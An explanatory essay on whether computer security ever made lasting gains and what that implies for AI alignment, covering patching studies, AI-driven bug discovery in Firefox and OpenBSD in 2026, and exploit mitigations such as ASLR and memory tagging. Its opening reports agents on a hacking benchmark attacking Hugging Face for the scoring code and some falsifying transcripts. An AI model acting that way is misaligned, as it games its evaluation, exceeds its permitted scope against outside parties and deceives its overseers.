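# Where computer security made lasting gains, and which AI safety work resembles them

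## The claim that computer security never converged, and how to test it

Computer security is the work of protecting software and data from people who want to misuse them. AI alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Some writers on alignment see computer security as a warning. They point out that security engineers have spent decades finding and patching flaws, yet attackers still break into ordinary software. In their view, the field never converged, meaning it never reached a state in which each round of repairs left noticeably less for attackers to find. If patching never made software secure, they argue, it looks like a poor plan for making a very capable AI safe.

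The claim answers the more hopeful view that developers can fix AI systems as problems turn up. Jan Leike, who leads the Alignment Science team at the AI company Anthropic, argues a version of this view in Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*: "We can evolve our mitigations and safeguards incrementally with our models." The economics blogger Nicholas Decker compares alignment to aviation safety, where nobody has a grand theory of crashes and engineers fix metal fatigue, then the next fault. Scott Alexander's *nicholas decker in hell* (2026) replies that AI systems, unlike aircraft, can work against their own tests. In his example, from July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were each supposed to work alone on a hacking benchmark shared a message board. Several hundred of them attacked the company Hugging Face in search of the benchmark's scoring code. METR, an organisation that evaluates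 AI models, found 96 agents with falsified transcripts. Alexander does not mention computer security, but it is the branch of engineering where this kind of opposition is normal.

### Who makes the claim, and why

The best-known use of the comparison is in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, which argues that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. Its tenth chapter is about why the problem is hard, and the chapter's online companion, *A Cursed Problem*, describes the task as getting useful work from a superintelligence "reliably and without causing a catastrophe". According to McAleese's *IABIED Book Review* (2026), the book likens this task to work on space probes, nuclear reactors and computer security. Security is included because its designers have to guard against intelligent adversaries who hunt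 for flaws, as well as ordinary engineering errors.

That claim is about difficulty, and it is weaker than the claim that security never converged, because a very hard field can still make progress. Yudkowsky's older writing also emphasizes difficulty. In his dialogue *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017), a security professional tries to persuade a doubtful philanthropist that writing secure software is a separate and difficult subject. *AI safety mindset* (2017), a reference page that he wrote with others, repeats an old maxim of cryptographers that anyone can invent a scheme they can't break themselves, and the hard part is inventing one that nobody else can break.

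The stronger claim comes from elspood, the pseudonym of a practitioner who has attacked and defended software for a living since 2000. *Security Mindset* (2022), elspood's list of lessons for alignment, argues that after decades of experience, and with dozens of kinds of bug well understood, "we still cannot produce secure software". It also proposes testing a program by offering a year-long, million-dollar bounty, open to anyone, for any flaw in it. It predicts that probably no more than a few non-trivial programs would get through the year without a payout.

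elspood is not alone in this. O'Reilly's *How Did We Get Here?*, a book chapter about the security industry, pictures it as a snake that eats its own tail and grows with every bite, after roughly 25 years of attackers and defenders squaring off. *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?* (2025) finds the same loop in language models, where attackers discover a method, defenders patch that method, and the attackers look for another.

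elspood gives the reasons mostly as stories. One client hired elspood every year to test its website, and every year elspood reported the same hole. It was a cross-site scripting flaw, which lets an attacker plant a script in a page so that other visitors' browsers run it. The client would write a longer filter to catch last year's attack, and elspood would then write an attack that the filter missed. The real cure was to encode text from users so that browsers could only display it. A filter of known attacks looks backwards, and an intelligent adversary just moves to whatever is not on the list.

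Attackers also have an advantage because they need only one flaw, while a defender has to find every one. This is why elspood's bounty test is so severe. Each new feature also brings its own flaws, so new ones appear while engineers are still fixing the old ones. elspood used to ask development teams to write three "abuser stories" for each feature they planned, describing ways somebody might misuse it. For example, a customer might order 2^64+1 items, a number just too big for the usual storage, or pay minus $100 and then ask for a refund.

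The first reply is that people notice failures and overlook successes. A commenter on LessWrong, the forum that carried elspood's post, argued that readers would still remember the failures even if there were far more evidence of success. The commenter added that a security analyst who rightly dismisses an attack as unimportant gets little credit, because the judgement looks obvious in hindsight. An analyst who warns of an attack that never comes isn't blamed, because everyone forgets the warning. So analysts list every danger they can think of and take credit for those that occur.

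The commenter has a point. Break-ins prevented by a well-built login page don't make the news. But the commenter offers no count of the successes, and the incentive to exaggerate applies to warnings, whereas a bounty programme normally pays for flaws that somebody can demonstrate. Failures also go unrecorded. *Security Principles*, a chapter of the textbook for CS161, a security course at Berkeley, tells students to assume that an attacker can interact with their systems without anyone noticing. Because both successes and failures are undercounted, general impressions of the field are weak evidence of either success or failure.

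Some of elspood's own evidence is about money. In elspood's experience, the most reliable predictor of an organisation's defect rate was how far its leaders supported security work. One employer threatened to sack any developer who closed a security defect without fixing it. Most companies had weaker reasons to care. The retailer TJX, for example, suffered one of the largest data breaches in history and paid millions of dollars in fines, but its share price recovered quickly. So the poor state of much software partly reflects what companies were willing to spend, and not all of it is evidence of a limit on what engineers can do.

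### One bug, and the words for it

Testing the claim requires some technical terms, most of which can be explained with a single bug. Suppose a program asks for a user name. The programmer sets aside 16 bytes of memory for the answer (one byte holds one ordinary letter) and copies in whatever arrives without checking its length. Just past those 16 bytes, the machine stores data it needs to continue running the program. In a simple layout, this is 8 bytes that help restore the state of the function that asked for the name, then 8 bytes that hold the return address, which is where in the program the processor resumes after handling the name.

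A user who types "Margaret" does no harm, because the name fits in the 16-byte space. In a buffer overflow, an attacker sends more than fits, say 32 bytes. The first 16 fill the space, the next 8 overwrite the saved state, and the last 8 replace the return address with one the attacker chose. When the function ends, the processor jumps to that address. If the attacker has already put instructions there and the machine has no further defences, the processor runs them.

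The missing length check is a *vulnerability*, a flaw in software that lets someone break its security rules. The 32 bytes are an *exploit*, a working attack that uses one or more vulnerabilities. The two need to be counted separately because many vulnerabilities never get an exploit. Suppose the flaw is in the part of a web browser that draws pages, and that this part has limited access to the rest of the computer. The attacker controls little beyond the page-drawing code and has to find another flaw to get further. Several exploits used in sequence, none of which gives full control alone, are an *exploit chain*. A vulnerability that an attacker uses before the vendor has a fix for it is a *zero-day*.

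Programmers have made this mistake in many programs. All the vulnerabilities that arise from one kind of mistake form a *bug class*, and buffer overflows are one such class. They belong to a larger family, *memory-safety bugs*, in which a program reads or writes memory that it should not. Another member is the use-after-free, where a program gives memory back to the system and then keeps using it, even though it may now hold other data.

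One added line that compares two lengths repairs the user-name program. It does nothing for the next program with the same mistake in it.

### What "converged" could mean

By the strictest definition, a field has converged when no bugs remain. Everyone in the dispute agrees that computer security has not converged in this sense. Schneier and Raghavan (2026), in *What Anthropic's Mythos Means for the Future of Cybersecurity*, note that an AI model, Claude Mythos Preview, found flaws in operating systems and internet infrastructure that thousands of developers had missed. elspood goes further, saying that real assurance would take formal proofs, which are "provably impossible". This claim rests on the halting problem, a theorem that no program can work out, for every other program, whether that program will ever stop. A reader commenting on elspood's post objected that the theorem rules out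 only a checker that gives the right verdict on every program. A checker that may answer "secure", "insecure" or "uncertain" is still possible, and developers could rewrite any uncertain program until it passed. elspood accepted a version of this point, and the reader called the job "fiendishly difficult" in practice.

A bug class can also disappear while other bugs remain. elspood, who holds the non-convergence claim most firmly, concedes a good deal here. After failing for a decade to "solve" software security, elspood spent years looking for ways to eliminate whole classes of bugs, and found scalable ones for roughly 80% of the vulnerabilities in web applications. elspood called a solution scalable only if it made developers unable to introduce the bug at all. Buffer overflows, for example, vanished from web applications once developers there could no longer manage memory directly. elspood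 presents the 80% as a disappointment, but it could equally support the other side, though it is one practitioner's estimate and comes with no data. Another reader in the same thread wrote that ending large classes of zero-days "hasn't happened". Both statements can be true, because a class can be gone from web applications and still be common in the operating system underneath them.

On the last reading, attacks come to cost more than most attackers can pay. The *Computer Security* slides for CS61A, another Berkeley course, list "Security is Economics" as a principle. The effect of a defence depends on who the attackers are. A Rutgers study guide describes a range from "script kiddies", unskilled people who use other people's tools, to advanced persistent threats, skilled groups that stay with a chosen target for a long time. Raising the price of a break-in from a thousand dollars to a million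 would stop nearly all the script kiddies but perhaps none of the advanced groups.

elspood's bounty test looks different in this light. A program that survives a $10,000 bounty for a year and then falls to a $1 million one still has bugs, yet it is out of reach for most of the people who might want to attack it. In the comments elspood treats bounties in just this way, and suggests raising the reward on an alignment proposal until the lack of any claimant becomes a strong signal.

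The readings are not equally useful to someone worried about superintelligence, because no adversary can exploit a bug that no longer exists, while a high price is little comfort against an adversary more capable than any human group. The history of security also cannot test one part of Yudkowsky and Soares's argument. Adler's review of the book (2025) stresses that they think humanity could solve alignment with enough iteration, but they fear that the iteration will stop. In their account, a gap separates AIs too weak to kill everyone from AIs strong enough to do so, and every safeguard has to work "after the gap, on the first try". Security engineers have always had another try, and learned much of what they know from attacks that had already succeeded. Other researchers doubt that there is any such gap. Garriga-Alonso, whom Transformer quotes, thinks developers can fail at alignment many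 times "and still be OK". One critic whom McAleese summarises rejects the comparison with security entirely, because neural networks often become more robust as they grow, while added complexity in security usually means more places to fail. Old records of software bugs will not settle either dispute, but they can test the part of the claim about whether repairs accumulate when engineers do get to try again.

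### Measuring a durable gain

The test's standard of success is a *durable gain*, a measured security improvement that persists after attackers have had years to adapt. An improvement counts as measured only if there are figures from before and after the defence was introduced. It must last for years because almost any new obstacle works for a few months, as elspood's client found with each new filter. Attackers must also have kept trying, since a product that has lost its users will see fewer attacks even if it is badly written.

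Software security is hard to measure. Engineers can test the strength of a steel bar twice and get the same result, but the National Academies' *Cyber Hard Problems* (2025) reports that few predictive security metrics for software are "reliable, quantifiable, and repeatable". Only a handful of partial measures exist, and each can be misleading.

*Bugs per million lines of code* divides the number of known flaws in a program by its size. It counts only flaws that somebody has found, so the figure rises when search tools improve and falls when people search less, even if the code hasn't changed.

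The *share of a class* is the proportion of a product's vulnerabilities that come from one kind of mistake. It means little without the raw count. Suppose a product has 100 reported vulnerabilities a year and 70 of them are memory-safety bugs. If its engineers halve every kind of bug, the share stays at 70% despite the large gain. If the memory-safety bugs stay at 70 while all the others climb from 30 to 70, the share drops to half even though nothing has improved.

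*Exploit prices* are the closest measure of convergence in the economic sense. Brokers buy working exploits and resell them. A rising price could mean that exploits have become harder to make, but it could equally mean that more buyers have entered the market. Most public figures are also offers, which are not evidence that anyone sold at that price.

The *length of exploit chains* is the number of separate vulnerabilities an attacker has to combine to take over a device. A longer chain normally means more work, but the count doesn't reflect how hard each vulnerability is to find. Four easy ones can take less work to find than one hard one, and occasionally someone finds a single flaw that makes most of the chain unnecessary.

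*Attacks seen in the wild*, meaning attacks on real victims, are what everyone ultimately cares about, but counts of them depend on detection. A vendor that hires more investigators will report more attacks, and one whose attackers have become stealthier will report fewer. The count also falls when attackers move from a hardened product to a weaker one, which helps the hardened product's users but may not help anyone else.

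Whichever of these measures is used, it also matters whose software the figures describe. Good data tends to come from large, well-staffed companies, and *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) argues that most organisations are very different. It describes "trailing-edge organizations" that depend on legacy software, staff their security roles poorly and struggle to follow best practice. A browser maker might remove a class of bugs from its newest release and publish excellent figures while a hospital still runs the version it installed six years ago.

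## Finding and patching bugs one at a time

Patching is the simplest form of iteration. Someone finds a vulnerability, a developer fixes it, users install the new version, and the search starts again. If repairs in computer security don't accumulate, we should find evidence of that in patching.

### When patching can get ahead

The number of undiscovered vulnerabilities in a program falls only while developers remove them faster than new code adds them. For example, a browser might have 1,000 undiscovered vulnerabilities and gain another 100 a year from new features. If its team fixes 80 a year, the total keeps growing. Fixing 300 a year would clear the backlog in five years if every bug were equally easy to find, but in practice the hard ones tend to be found last.

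Even a shrinking stock of bugs may not help much, because attackers may be finding different bugs from the ones defenders fix. Suppose a program has 10,000 vulnerabilities, of which defenders fix 100 and attackers find 10. If both sides search at random, each of the attackers' ten has a 1% chance of being among those fixed, so the fixes would remove an average of 0.1 of the ten. If both sides tend to notice the same obvious mistakes, the same 100 fixes could remove most of them.

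Eric Rescorla (2004), in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, turned this point into a test of whether a defender who finds a bug should announce it. The announcement itself does harm, because attackers read it and break into machines whose owners haven't installed the fix. Call that harm B. If the defender keeps quiet and no attacker ever finds the bug, there is no harm at all. If an attacker does find it, victims suffer some extra harm A while the attack is still secret, and then B as well once the news gets out. If p is the chance that an attacker rediscovers the bug, announcing it reduces the expected harm only when

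p × (A + B) > B

If the secret phase increases the harm by a fifth, p has to exceed 83%. Rescorla doubted that the secret phase usually adds much, because heavy use of an attack tends to expose it.

The remaining term, p, is hard to observe. In a June 2004 email exchange, a critic named Thor Lancelot Simon told Rescorla that, in his experience, other people were likely to find the same bugs he did. Rescorla replied that the rate of independent rediscovery was an open question and needed more study.

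### Two studies of whether the bugs run out

Rescorla also looked for direct signs that the stock of bugs was shrinking. He used ICAT, an index of vulnerabilities run by the US standards agency NIST, to follow four operating system releases: Windows NT 4.0, Solaris 2.5.1, FreeBSD 4.0 and Red Hat Linux 7.0. Each release has a fixed set of bugs on the day it ships, so following a single release excludes bugs from newer code. If patching depletes that set, people should report fewer bugs as the release ages.

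He found no statistically significant decline in any of the four. He then grouped vulnerabilities by the year they entered the code, from 1997 to 2000, and saw a clear decline only for 1999. When he pooled all 1,391 vulnerabilities he could date, without correcting for biases that exaggerate depletion, the pool of undiscovered bugs still shrank slowly. His paper gives the half-life, the time people take to find half of the bugs, as about 2.5 years in one place and 3.5 in another, while the fitted curve implies about 2.8. On that curve, a bug nobody has found yet has roughly a 22% chance of being found in the next year.

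Rescorla concluded that he could not rule out a constant rate of discovery, which is weaker than showing that the rate was constant. The rate did trend downwards in three of his four releases, but FreeBSD had only 39 vulnerabilities and Red Hat 51, so a real decline could have gone undetected.

Daniel Whelan (2004), replying on the Bugtraq mailing list, compared Rescorla's reasoning to that of a sailor on a sinking ship who bails for a while, sees that the water isn't going down, and goes off to trim the sails. The analogy suits a program that keeps gaining features, but it suits Rescorla's four releases less well. A finished release gains few new bugs, so fixing bugs should reduce the number left.

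Better data gave a more hopeful result. Ozment and Schechter, in *Milk or Wine* (2006), pointed out that ICAT often failed to record that a flaw also affected older versions of a program, which made old bugs look new. They chose OpenBSD, a free operating system whose developers put security first, and searched its source code for the version in which each vulnerability first appeared. Their data covered fifteen versions and 140 vulnerabilities reported between May 1998 and November 2005. Of these, 87 were "foundational", meaning already present in the first version studied.

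Reports of foundational vulnerabilities fell from 58 in the first half of the period to 28 in the second, a statistically significant drop. By the estimate of one model that fitted the data, people had found 67.6% of the foundational vulnerabilities by the end of the period, which would leave about 40 undiscovered. Progress was slow, though, as it took more than two and a half years to find the first half of those eventually reported.

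OpenBSD was also a favourable case, because its developers had carried out an extensive security audit before the study period began. Ozment and Schechter picked it partly for its reputation. They reasoned that if even OpenBSD didn't improve, less careful projects presumably wouldn't either. An improvement in OpenBSD is much weaker evidence about those projects. XRDS's *Measuring the Occurrence of Security Bugs through Software Evolution* reports no general rise or fall in security bugs across projects, but strong trends in both directions within individual projects.

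In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues extended the OpenBSD data to 2020 and added 1,630 vulnerabilities from nine years of the Firefox browser. In both programs, known vulnerabilities per million lines of code generally fell from one release to the next. The improvement came mainly from repairs to existing code, since new code was not reliably safer than old code. But Shi and colleagues acknowledge that the newest releases look best partly because people have had the least time to find their bugs.

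How hard people search for bugs distorts any count of known bugs, and none of these studies could correct for it. *The Impact of a Major Security Event on an Open Source Project* (2020) follows the encryption library OpenSSL after a serious flaw in it, Heartbleed, became public in 2014. OpenSSL's developers tripled the number of changes they made to the code each month, and by the end of 2016 they had found and fixed 91 vulnerabilities. The code also became much less complex, so they were finding many vulnerabilities while the software was getting better.

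### What fuzzing left behind

Fuzzing lets developers search for bugs much more intensively without hiring more people. A fuzzer feeds a program millions of randomly generated inputs and checks for crashes. Other tools, such as AddressSanitizer, detect when the program accesses memory it shouldn't, so a machine can confirm many of the bugs as well as find them.

Some people feared that fuzzers would mainly help attackers. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) say that fuzzers did help attackers but are now an important part of defence, with projects such as OSS-Fuzz using them to test widely used open-source software. They also say that people have audited the major operating systems and browsers so often that almost all the trivial bugs are gone. Carlini and colleagues work at Anthropic, which makes the model they were assessing,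 but this claim does little to promote it, since it means that earlier tools had already achieved a lot.

Fuzzers had missed many bugs. Anthropic's researchers ran their models once on each of about 7,000 entry points into software from the OSS-Fuzz collection. Mythos Preview caused 595 crashes at the two lowest of five severity levels, more than twice as many as either of two earlier models.

One bug the model found, in the video library FFmpeg, is of a kind that fuzzers tend to miss. In the common H.264 video format, each frame consists of one or more slices, and FFmpeg keeps a table of which slice each part of the frame belongs to. In that table, the number 65,535 means "no slice yet". FFmpeg numbers slices from zero, so if an attacker builds a frame with 65,536 slices, the last one gets the number 65,535. FFmpeg then treats an empty position as part of that slice and writes outside the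 memory set aside for the frame. Ordinary video has a handful of slices per frame, and a random input is very unlikely to have 65,536. The mistake dates from 2003, and a rewrite in 2010 turned it into a vulnerability. Researchers had published papers on fuzzing this kind of software, yet nobody found the flaw for 16 years. Carlini and colleagues did not rate it as critical, because they thought it would be hard to turn into a working exploit.

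The OpenBSD find was older and more serious. When two computers exchange data over the internet, the receiver can tell the sender which ranges of bytes have arrived, and the sender keeps a list of the gaps. OpenBSD checked that the end of each reported range was plausible, but not the start. Certain reports could crash the machine by making it delete the only gap on its list and then try to attach a new gap to the deleted one. For this to happen, the start of the range had to test as both below the gap and above the highest byte received so far, which was possible only because the numbers labeling the bytes wrap around to zero after about four billion. An attacker could make both comparisons true by placing the start about two billion away from the real data.

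An attacker could use this to crash any OpenBSD machine that accepted such connections. The flaw had been there for 27 years. It was the most serious flaw Mythos Preview found in a thousand runs on OpenBSD. Together, the runs cost under $20,000 and produced several dozen other findings. The run that found this flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed.

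OpenBSD added the faulty feature in 1998, so the bug was in the code for most of the period Ozment and Schechter studied, but it was not among their 140 bugs. Their estimate of how long bugs survive could include only bugs that somebody had found, so they presented it as a lower bound. The results of the thousand runs were still consistent with patching having made OpenBSD more secure, since the worst was a crash, which does not give an attacker control of the machine.

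### Firefox in 2026

Firefox is a better example of what happens when a large project starts using these tools. According to Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*, Firefox's developers shipped 20 to 30 security fixes in a typical month of 2025. The number rose to between 60 and 70 in February and March 2026, then to 423 in April.

Mozilla had tried using language models to review code before, but too many of their reports were wrong. Its newer system assigned copies of a model to particular files and had them write test cases that triggered the suspected bugs, so engineers could discard reports that nobody could reproduce. Mozilla credited Mythos Preview with 271 of the bugs it fixed in Firefox 150. Outsiders reported another 41 of April's total. Mozilla found the remaining 111 itself, about a third of them with older techniques such as fuzzing and the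 rest with Mythos Preview or other models.

Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 bugs as high severity, 80 as moderate and 11 as low. A high rating means that ordinary behaviour, such as visiting a web page, could trigger the bug. It doesn't mean that anyone had an exploit, because Mozilla usually assumes that a memory error could be exploited and fixes it without checking.

One of the bugs, in code that transforms web documents, had been there for 20 years, and another, in an element used to label parts of a form, for 15. Triggering a third required a table with more than 65,535 rows, and fuzzers had missed it for years, as they had missed the FFmpeg flaw.

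After April, the figures are harder to compare. Software makers identify publicly disclosed vulnerabilities by CVE numbers, and until the autumn Mozilla often grouped many internally found bugs under one number. In Firefox 150, three such numbers covered 316 bugs. Mozilla's security advisory for Firefox 154, published on 18 August, lists 58 CVE numbers, but four of them cover groups of unstated size. Braun and Kerschbaumer (2026) explain in *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3* that Mozilla now gives each internally found memory-safety bug its own number.

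Firefox 159, released on 27 October, had 167 entries, 108 of them high severity, according to Tamindir's *Firefox 159'da 167 Açık Kapandı, 41'ini OpenAI Bildirdi* (2026). This total can't be compared with the 58 entries in August because the counting method changed. But most entries now stand for one bug, so it is reasonable to compare the 167 with the 20 to 30 individual fixes that Mozilla used to ship in a month. Firefox 158 had come out only two weeks earlier. Six months after the surge in April, new bugs were still turning up in large numbers.

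Krebs on Security's *Patch Tuesday, May 2026 Edition* (2026) reports that Apple, Google, Microsoft, Mozilla and Oracle were among the software makers fixing near-record numbers of bugs, releasing patches more often, or both.

### A failure to converge, or the start of a cleanup?

The bugs found in 2026 show that earlier patching had left bugs in Firefox, and even in OpenBSD. Report rates had fallen for years partly because of the limits of the people and tools doing the searching, so a quiet period did not mean that few bugs remained.

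It's less clear whether defenders can now find and fix the bugs that remain. They might, because old code contains a limited number of bugs and finding them now costs much less. Carlini and colleagues expect defenders to benefit most in the end, because they can use the models to fix bugs before new code ships. Mozilla plans to scan changes as developers add them to Firefox, which would let fewer new bugs in and speed up the removal of old ones. Its engineers say they haven't found all of Firefox's hidden bugs but are pleased with the direction.

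AI may also weaken Rescorla's argument that defenders and attackers find different bugs. Anthropic's researchers told each copy of the model to focus on a different file, partly to avoid finding the same bug hundreds of times. This suggests that copies of one model would otherwise find many of the same bugs. If attackers use similar models, they are more likely to find the bugs that defenders find, so fixing those bugs does more good.

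But the harm from announcing a bug may be growing too. A fix can be visible in Firefox's public code before users have installed it, and an attacker can work backwards from the change to the flaw. In *Firefox : pourquoi Mozilla veut éviter de publier certains correctifs en même temps*, Thomas describes an experiment in which researchers at Epoch AI gave the model GLM 5.3 the information available when various versions of Firefox came out. They compromised six versions by combining several flaws. Mozilla has responded by spreading out some fixes, so that attackers get fewer clues to flaws in two layers of the browser's defences at once. It has also released new versions more often since September.

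Fixing bugs may be harder than finding them. As of April, software maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities that Anthropic's team had found with Mythos Preview, partly because people had to check the reports before sending them to maintainers. Finding a bug doesn't reduce the number left in the software until someone fixes it. Mozilla needed code from more than 100 people to handle its own surge of bugs, and a library that two volunteers maintain in their spare time doesn't have that many people to call on.

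The monthly totals can't show how close Firefox is to running out of old bugs, because the tools kept changing while Mozilla counted. A better test would run the same model over the same unchanged code every few months and see whether it found fewer bugs each time. The closest public evidence comes from a new searcher, OpenAI, which reported 41 of the bugs fixed in Firefox 159, most of them through its Codex Security agent. All 41 were high severity. Some may have been in code written since April, but if Firefox were close to running out of serious bugs, one outside team would be unlikely to find so many in a single release.

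## Exploit mitigations that made attacks more expensive

Patching only helps with bugs that somebody has found. To limit the damage from the rest, makers of operating systems and processors developed exploit mitigations, which leave a bug in place but make it harder to exploit. The main ones arrived over roughly 25 years, and most were developed to counter a technique that attackers had used to get past an earlier one.

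### Canaries and non-executable memory

In the user-name program described earlier, the attacker's 32 bytes ran past the 16-byte space for the name and replaced the return address. A *stack canary* is a secret random number that the compiler places between that space and the return address. Just before the function ends, the program checks the number and shuts down if it has changed. An overflow that reaches the return address also overwrites the canary, and an attacker who doesn't know the number can't put the right value back.

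A canary only catches overflows that overwrite it on the stack, the area of memory where functions keep temporary data. It doesn't help if a bug lets an attacker write directly to a later address, or if a second bug reveals the canary's secret value. It also doesn't protect the heap, where programs keep longer-lived data, and attackers came to rely more on heap bugs such as use-after-free. PortSwigger's *Exploit mitigation can only go so far*, an account of a 2019 talk by Microsoft security engineer Matt Miller, reports that buffer overruns had become less useful to attackers by then.

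Non-executable memory works no matter where in the program the bug is. Processors used to run any bytes in memory as instructions, so an attacker could send instructions as data and then make the program jump to them. Microsoft's version, Data Execution Prevention (DEP), marks the stack, the heap and other data areas as non-executable. The attacker in the user-name example could still replace the return address, but a jump to bytes sent as part of the name would crash the program.

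Attackers responded by reusing legitimate code in the program and its system libraries, which the processor has to be able to run. In *return-oriented programming*, the attacker fills the stack with return addresses. Each leads to a short fragment of this code, which performs one small step and then returns to the next fragment. Attackers often used these fragments to call a system function that makes a data area executable, after which their own instructions could run as before. In a 2010 assessment for Microsoft, Miller concluded that in most cases DEP alone could not stop attackers from running code of their choice.

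### Randomized addresses

Reusing code only works if the attacker knows where the code is. *Address space layout randomization* (ASLR) loads programs and libraries at unpredictable positions in memory, so an attacker who can replace a return address doesn't know which address to put in its place.

How well layout randomization works depends on the number of possible positions and on whether the layout changes after a wrong guess. With 16 bits of randomness, there are 65,536 equally likely positions. If the layout stays the same between attempts, the attacker can rule out each wrong position and needs about 32,768 tries on average. If the program picks a new layout after every failure, the attacker can't rule out any positions, and the average rises to 65,536. But a library moves as one block, so if another bug leaks a single address from it, the attacker can calculate where everything else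 in the library is and needs only one try.

Guessing was rarely practical on Windows, since a wrong guess usually crashes the program. According to Miller's assessment, Windows services and Internet Explorer generally stopped restarting after a certain number of crashes. If a program in the 16-bit example allowed only five tries, the attacker would succeed about once in 13,000 attacks.

So attackers looked for code that still loaded at a fixed address. Windows randomized a library's address only if its developer had switched the feature on, and one library without it could supply enough code fragments for an attack. Another technique, *heap spraying*, filled much of memory with copies of the attacker's data, so a guessed address was likely to land on one.

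Microsoft's *Software defense* describes how Windows 8 dealt with both. A program could now randomize every library that could be moved, even if the library's developer had not asked for this, and Internet Explorer 10 and Office 2013 did so by default. On 64-bit machines, Windows 8 also raised the number of possible positions for most libraries from 256 to 524,288. Programs could also choose a setting that gave their heaps and stacks about 16.8 million possible positions, which made spraying impractical because no computer had enough memory to fill so large a range.

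Extra positions don't help against a leak, though, because a leaked address is as useful among 16.8 million positions as among 256. Microsoft expected attackers to rely increasingly on leaks, and considered this an improvement because attackers would have one more difficult condition to meet. Many attacks that used to need one bug now needed one bug to read memory and another to write to it.

### Checking where the program jumps

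An attacker with both bugs could go back to reusing code. *Control-flow integrity* makes that harder by checking each jump before the processor makes it. Microsoft's Control Flow Guard checks that certain jumps lead to the start of a known function. Intel's Control-flow Enforcement Technology keeps a protected second copy of return addresses and stops the program if the two copies differ. Apple's *pointer authentication*, introduced in 2018 with the A12 chip, attaches a cryptographic signature to an address, so an attacker who overwrites the address also needs a valid signature for the new one.

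These checks can have flaws. Modern processors save time by guessing which instructions will come next and running them early. Apple's *Memory Integrity Enforcement* (2025) acknowledges that the company's first version of pointer authentication took measurably different amounts of time when the processor tried signatures during this early execution. An attacker could use the difference to identify the valid signature.

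An attacker can also exploit a program without changing any of its jumps. Suppose the program stores a number recording whether the current user is an administrator. An attacker who can change that number gains an administrator's powers while the program follows its ordinary path. In a 2017 keynote covered by Threatpost, Azimuth Security founder Mark Dowd predicted that the next generation of memory exploits would be *data-only* attacks of this kind.

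### Memory tagging

Memory tagging acts earlier, when the program makes the improper access. The system gives each block of memory a secret tag, and the program must present the same tag to use the block. Suppose a block of 16 bytes has tag 5 and the next block has tag 9. A program that writes a 17th byte is using tag 5 on memory tagged 9, so the processor stops the write and the system can shut the program down. Tagging can also catch a use-after-free, because the system gives a block a new tag when reusing it and the program's old reference stops working.

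The chip designer Arm published a tagging specification in 2019, mainly as a tool for finding bugs. Apple considered using it as a defence and found several weaknesses. In one mode the processor reported a bad access only after a delay, during which an attacker could act. The processor also didn't check access to untagged memory, such as a program's global settings, so an overflow from a tagged block could change them. Other researchers had also shown that the version in Google's Pixel phones leaked tags through timing differences, much as Apple's early pointer authentication had leaked signatures.

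Apple worked with Arm on a stricter specification and spent about five years building a system around it. Memory Integrity Enforcement, which Apple launched with the iPhone 17 in September 2025, checks tags immediately and is always on. It covers the kernel, which is the core of the operating system, and more than 70 other processes. Apple also redesigned how its software allocates memory to keep different types of data in separate areas, which stops many attacks that depend on putting one type of data where the program expects another. Tags then separate the smaller blocks inside each area, which limits the slowdown.

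An in-house team attacked the design from 2020 to 2025. It tried to rebuild exploit chains that spyware makers had used against Apple devices, including six that Apple describes, and could not rebuild any of them, even after substituting new bugs. Apple says the design doesn't stop a few kinds of bug, such as an overflow that stays inside one block. If a block holds both a user's name and the number that makes the user an administrator, the two share a tag, so an overflow from the name into the number passes the tag check. Apple considers such bugs extremely rare.

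Eight months later, the security firm Calif announced an attack that worked despite the new system on a Mac with Apple's M5 chip. The attack combined two kernel bugs and let an ordinary user take complete control of the machine. As Dowd had predicted, it was data-only. One of the firm's researchers found the bugs on 25 April 2026, and the team had a working exploit by 1 May. Claude Mythos Preview helped find the bugs and develop the exploit, but Calif says human experts were important because it was hard for the model to get past such a new mitigation alone.

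Calif held back its 55-page technical report until Apple could fix the bugs, so its announcement gave outsiders little to check. The attack was easier in one respect than the spyware chains Apple had tested, because the attacker already had an account on the machine. Even so, if the announcement is accurate, a small team needed about a week to get past a defence that had taken Apple five years to build.

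### Whether attacks became harder

When Miller assessed DEP and ASLR in 2010, exploits that defeated both already existed for browsers and other applications. But he reported that the vast majority of exploits didn't attempt this and instead targeted software that lacked one or both defences. Microsoft knew of no remote attack that had defeated both in the services built into Windows. This shows that attackers avoided the combination while easier targets were available, but not that they couldn't break it.

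In his 2019 talk, Miller showed that the number of vulnerabilities Microsoft fixed each year had been growing, while the number that attackers exploited had fallen steadily since 2010. Widespread attacks had become uncommon. According to MacSurfer's report of the talk, 90% of the zero-days that attackers used against Microsoft products in 2018 appeared in targeted attacks, and Miller said exploits now rarely appeared within 30 days of a patch unless they had existed before it.

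In those years, Microsoft also began opening risky Office documents in a protected mode and improved its sandboxes. Both changes could have reduced exploitation without DEP or ASLR. Criminals were also relying more on phishing and other ways of tricking people. The number of known attacks depends on detection as well. Stone (2020), writing for Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for zero-days, points out that if all defenders stopped looking, zero-day attacks would seem to have disappeared.

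Another of Miller's figures is easier to connect to mitigations. ZDNet reports that he found only about 40% of the Windows zero-days seen in attacks since 2015 worked on the latest version of Windows, and that mitigations were the reason in two out of three cases. The two-thirds must be a share of the failures, since only about 60% of the zero-days failed, so mitigations would have stopped roughly 40% of all the zero-days in his sample from working on the latest version. But attackers write exploits for the computers their targets use, and some may never have tried to make theirs work on the newest version.

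In his 2017 keynote, Dowd estimated that an attacker targeting Internet Explorer 6 or 7 could have a working exploit within a week. For Internet Explorer 11, with ASLR, DEP, Control Flow Guard and heap protections, he put it at two to four weeks. Attackers now had to force the browser to leak information, then find further bugs to escape its sandbox, and Dowd thought sandboxes had added the most time. Threatpost paraphrased him as saying that mitigations had "all but wiped out" exploits against Microsoft's servers. These are one expert's estimates, but Dowd knew the work at first hand.

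A two- to fourfold increase in working time makes attacks more expensive, but a well-funded spy agency can easily afford it. Ben Hawkes, who led Project Zero, said in response to Miller's 2019 talk that progress on browser mitigations had stalled and that attackers were ahead for the moment. He welcomed Microsoft's acceptance that mitigations and sandboxes alone would not solve the problem.

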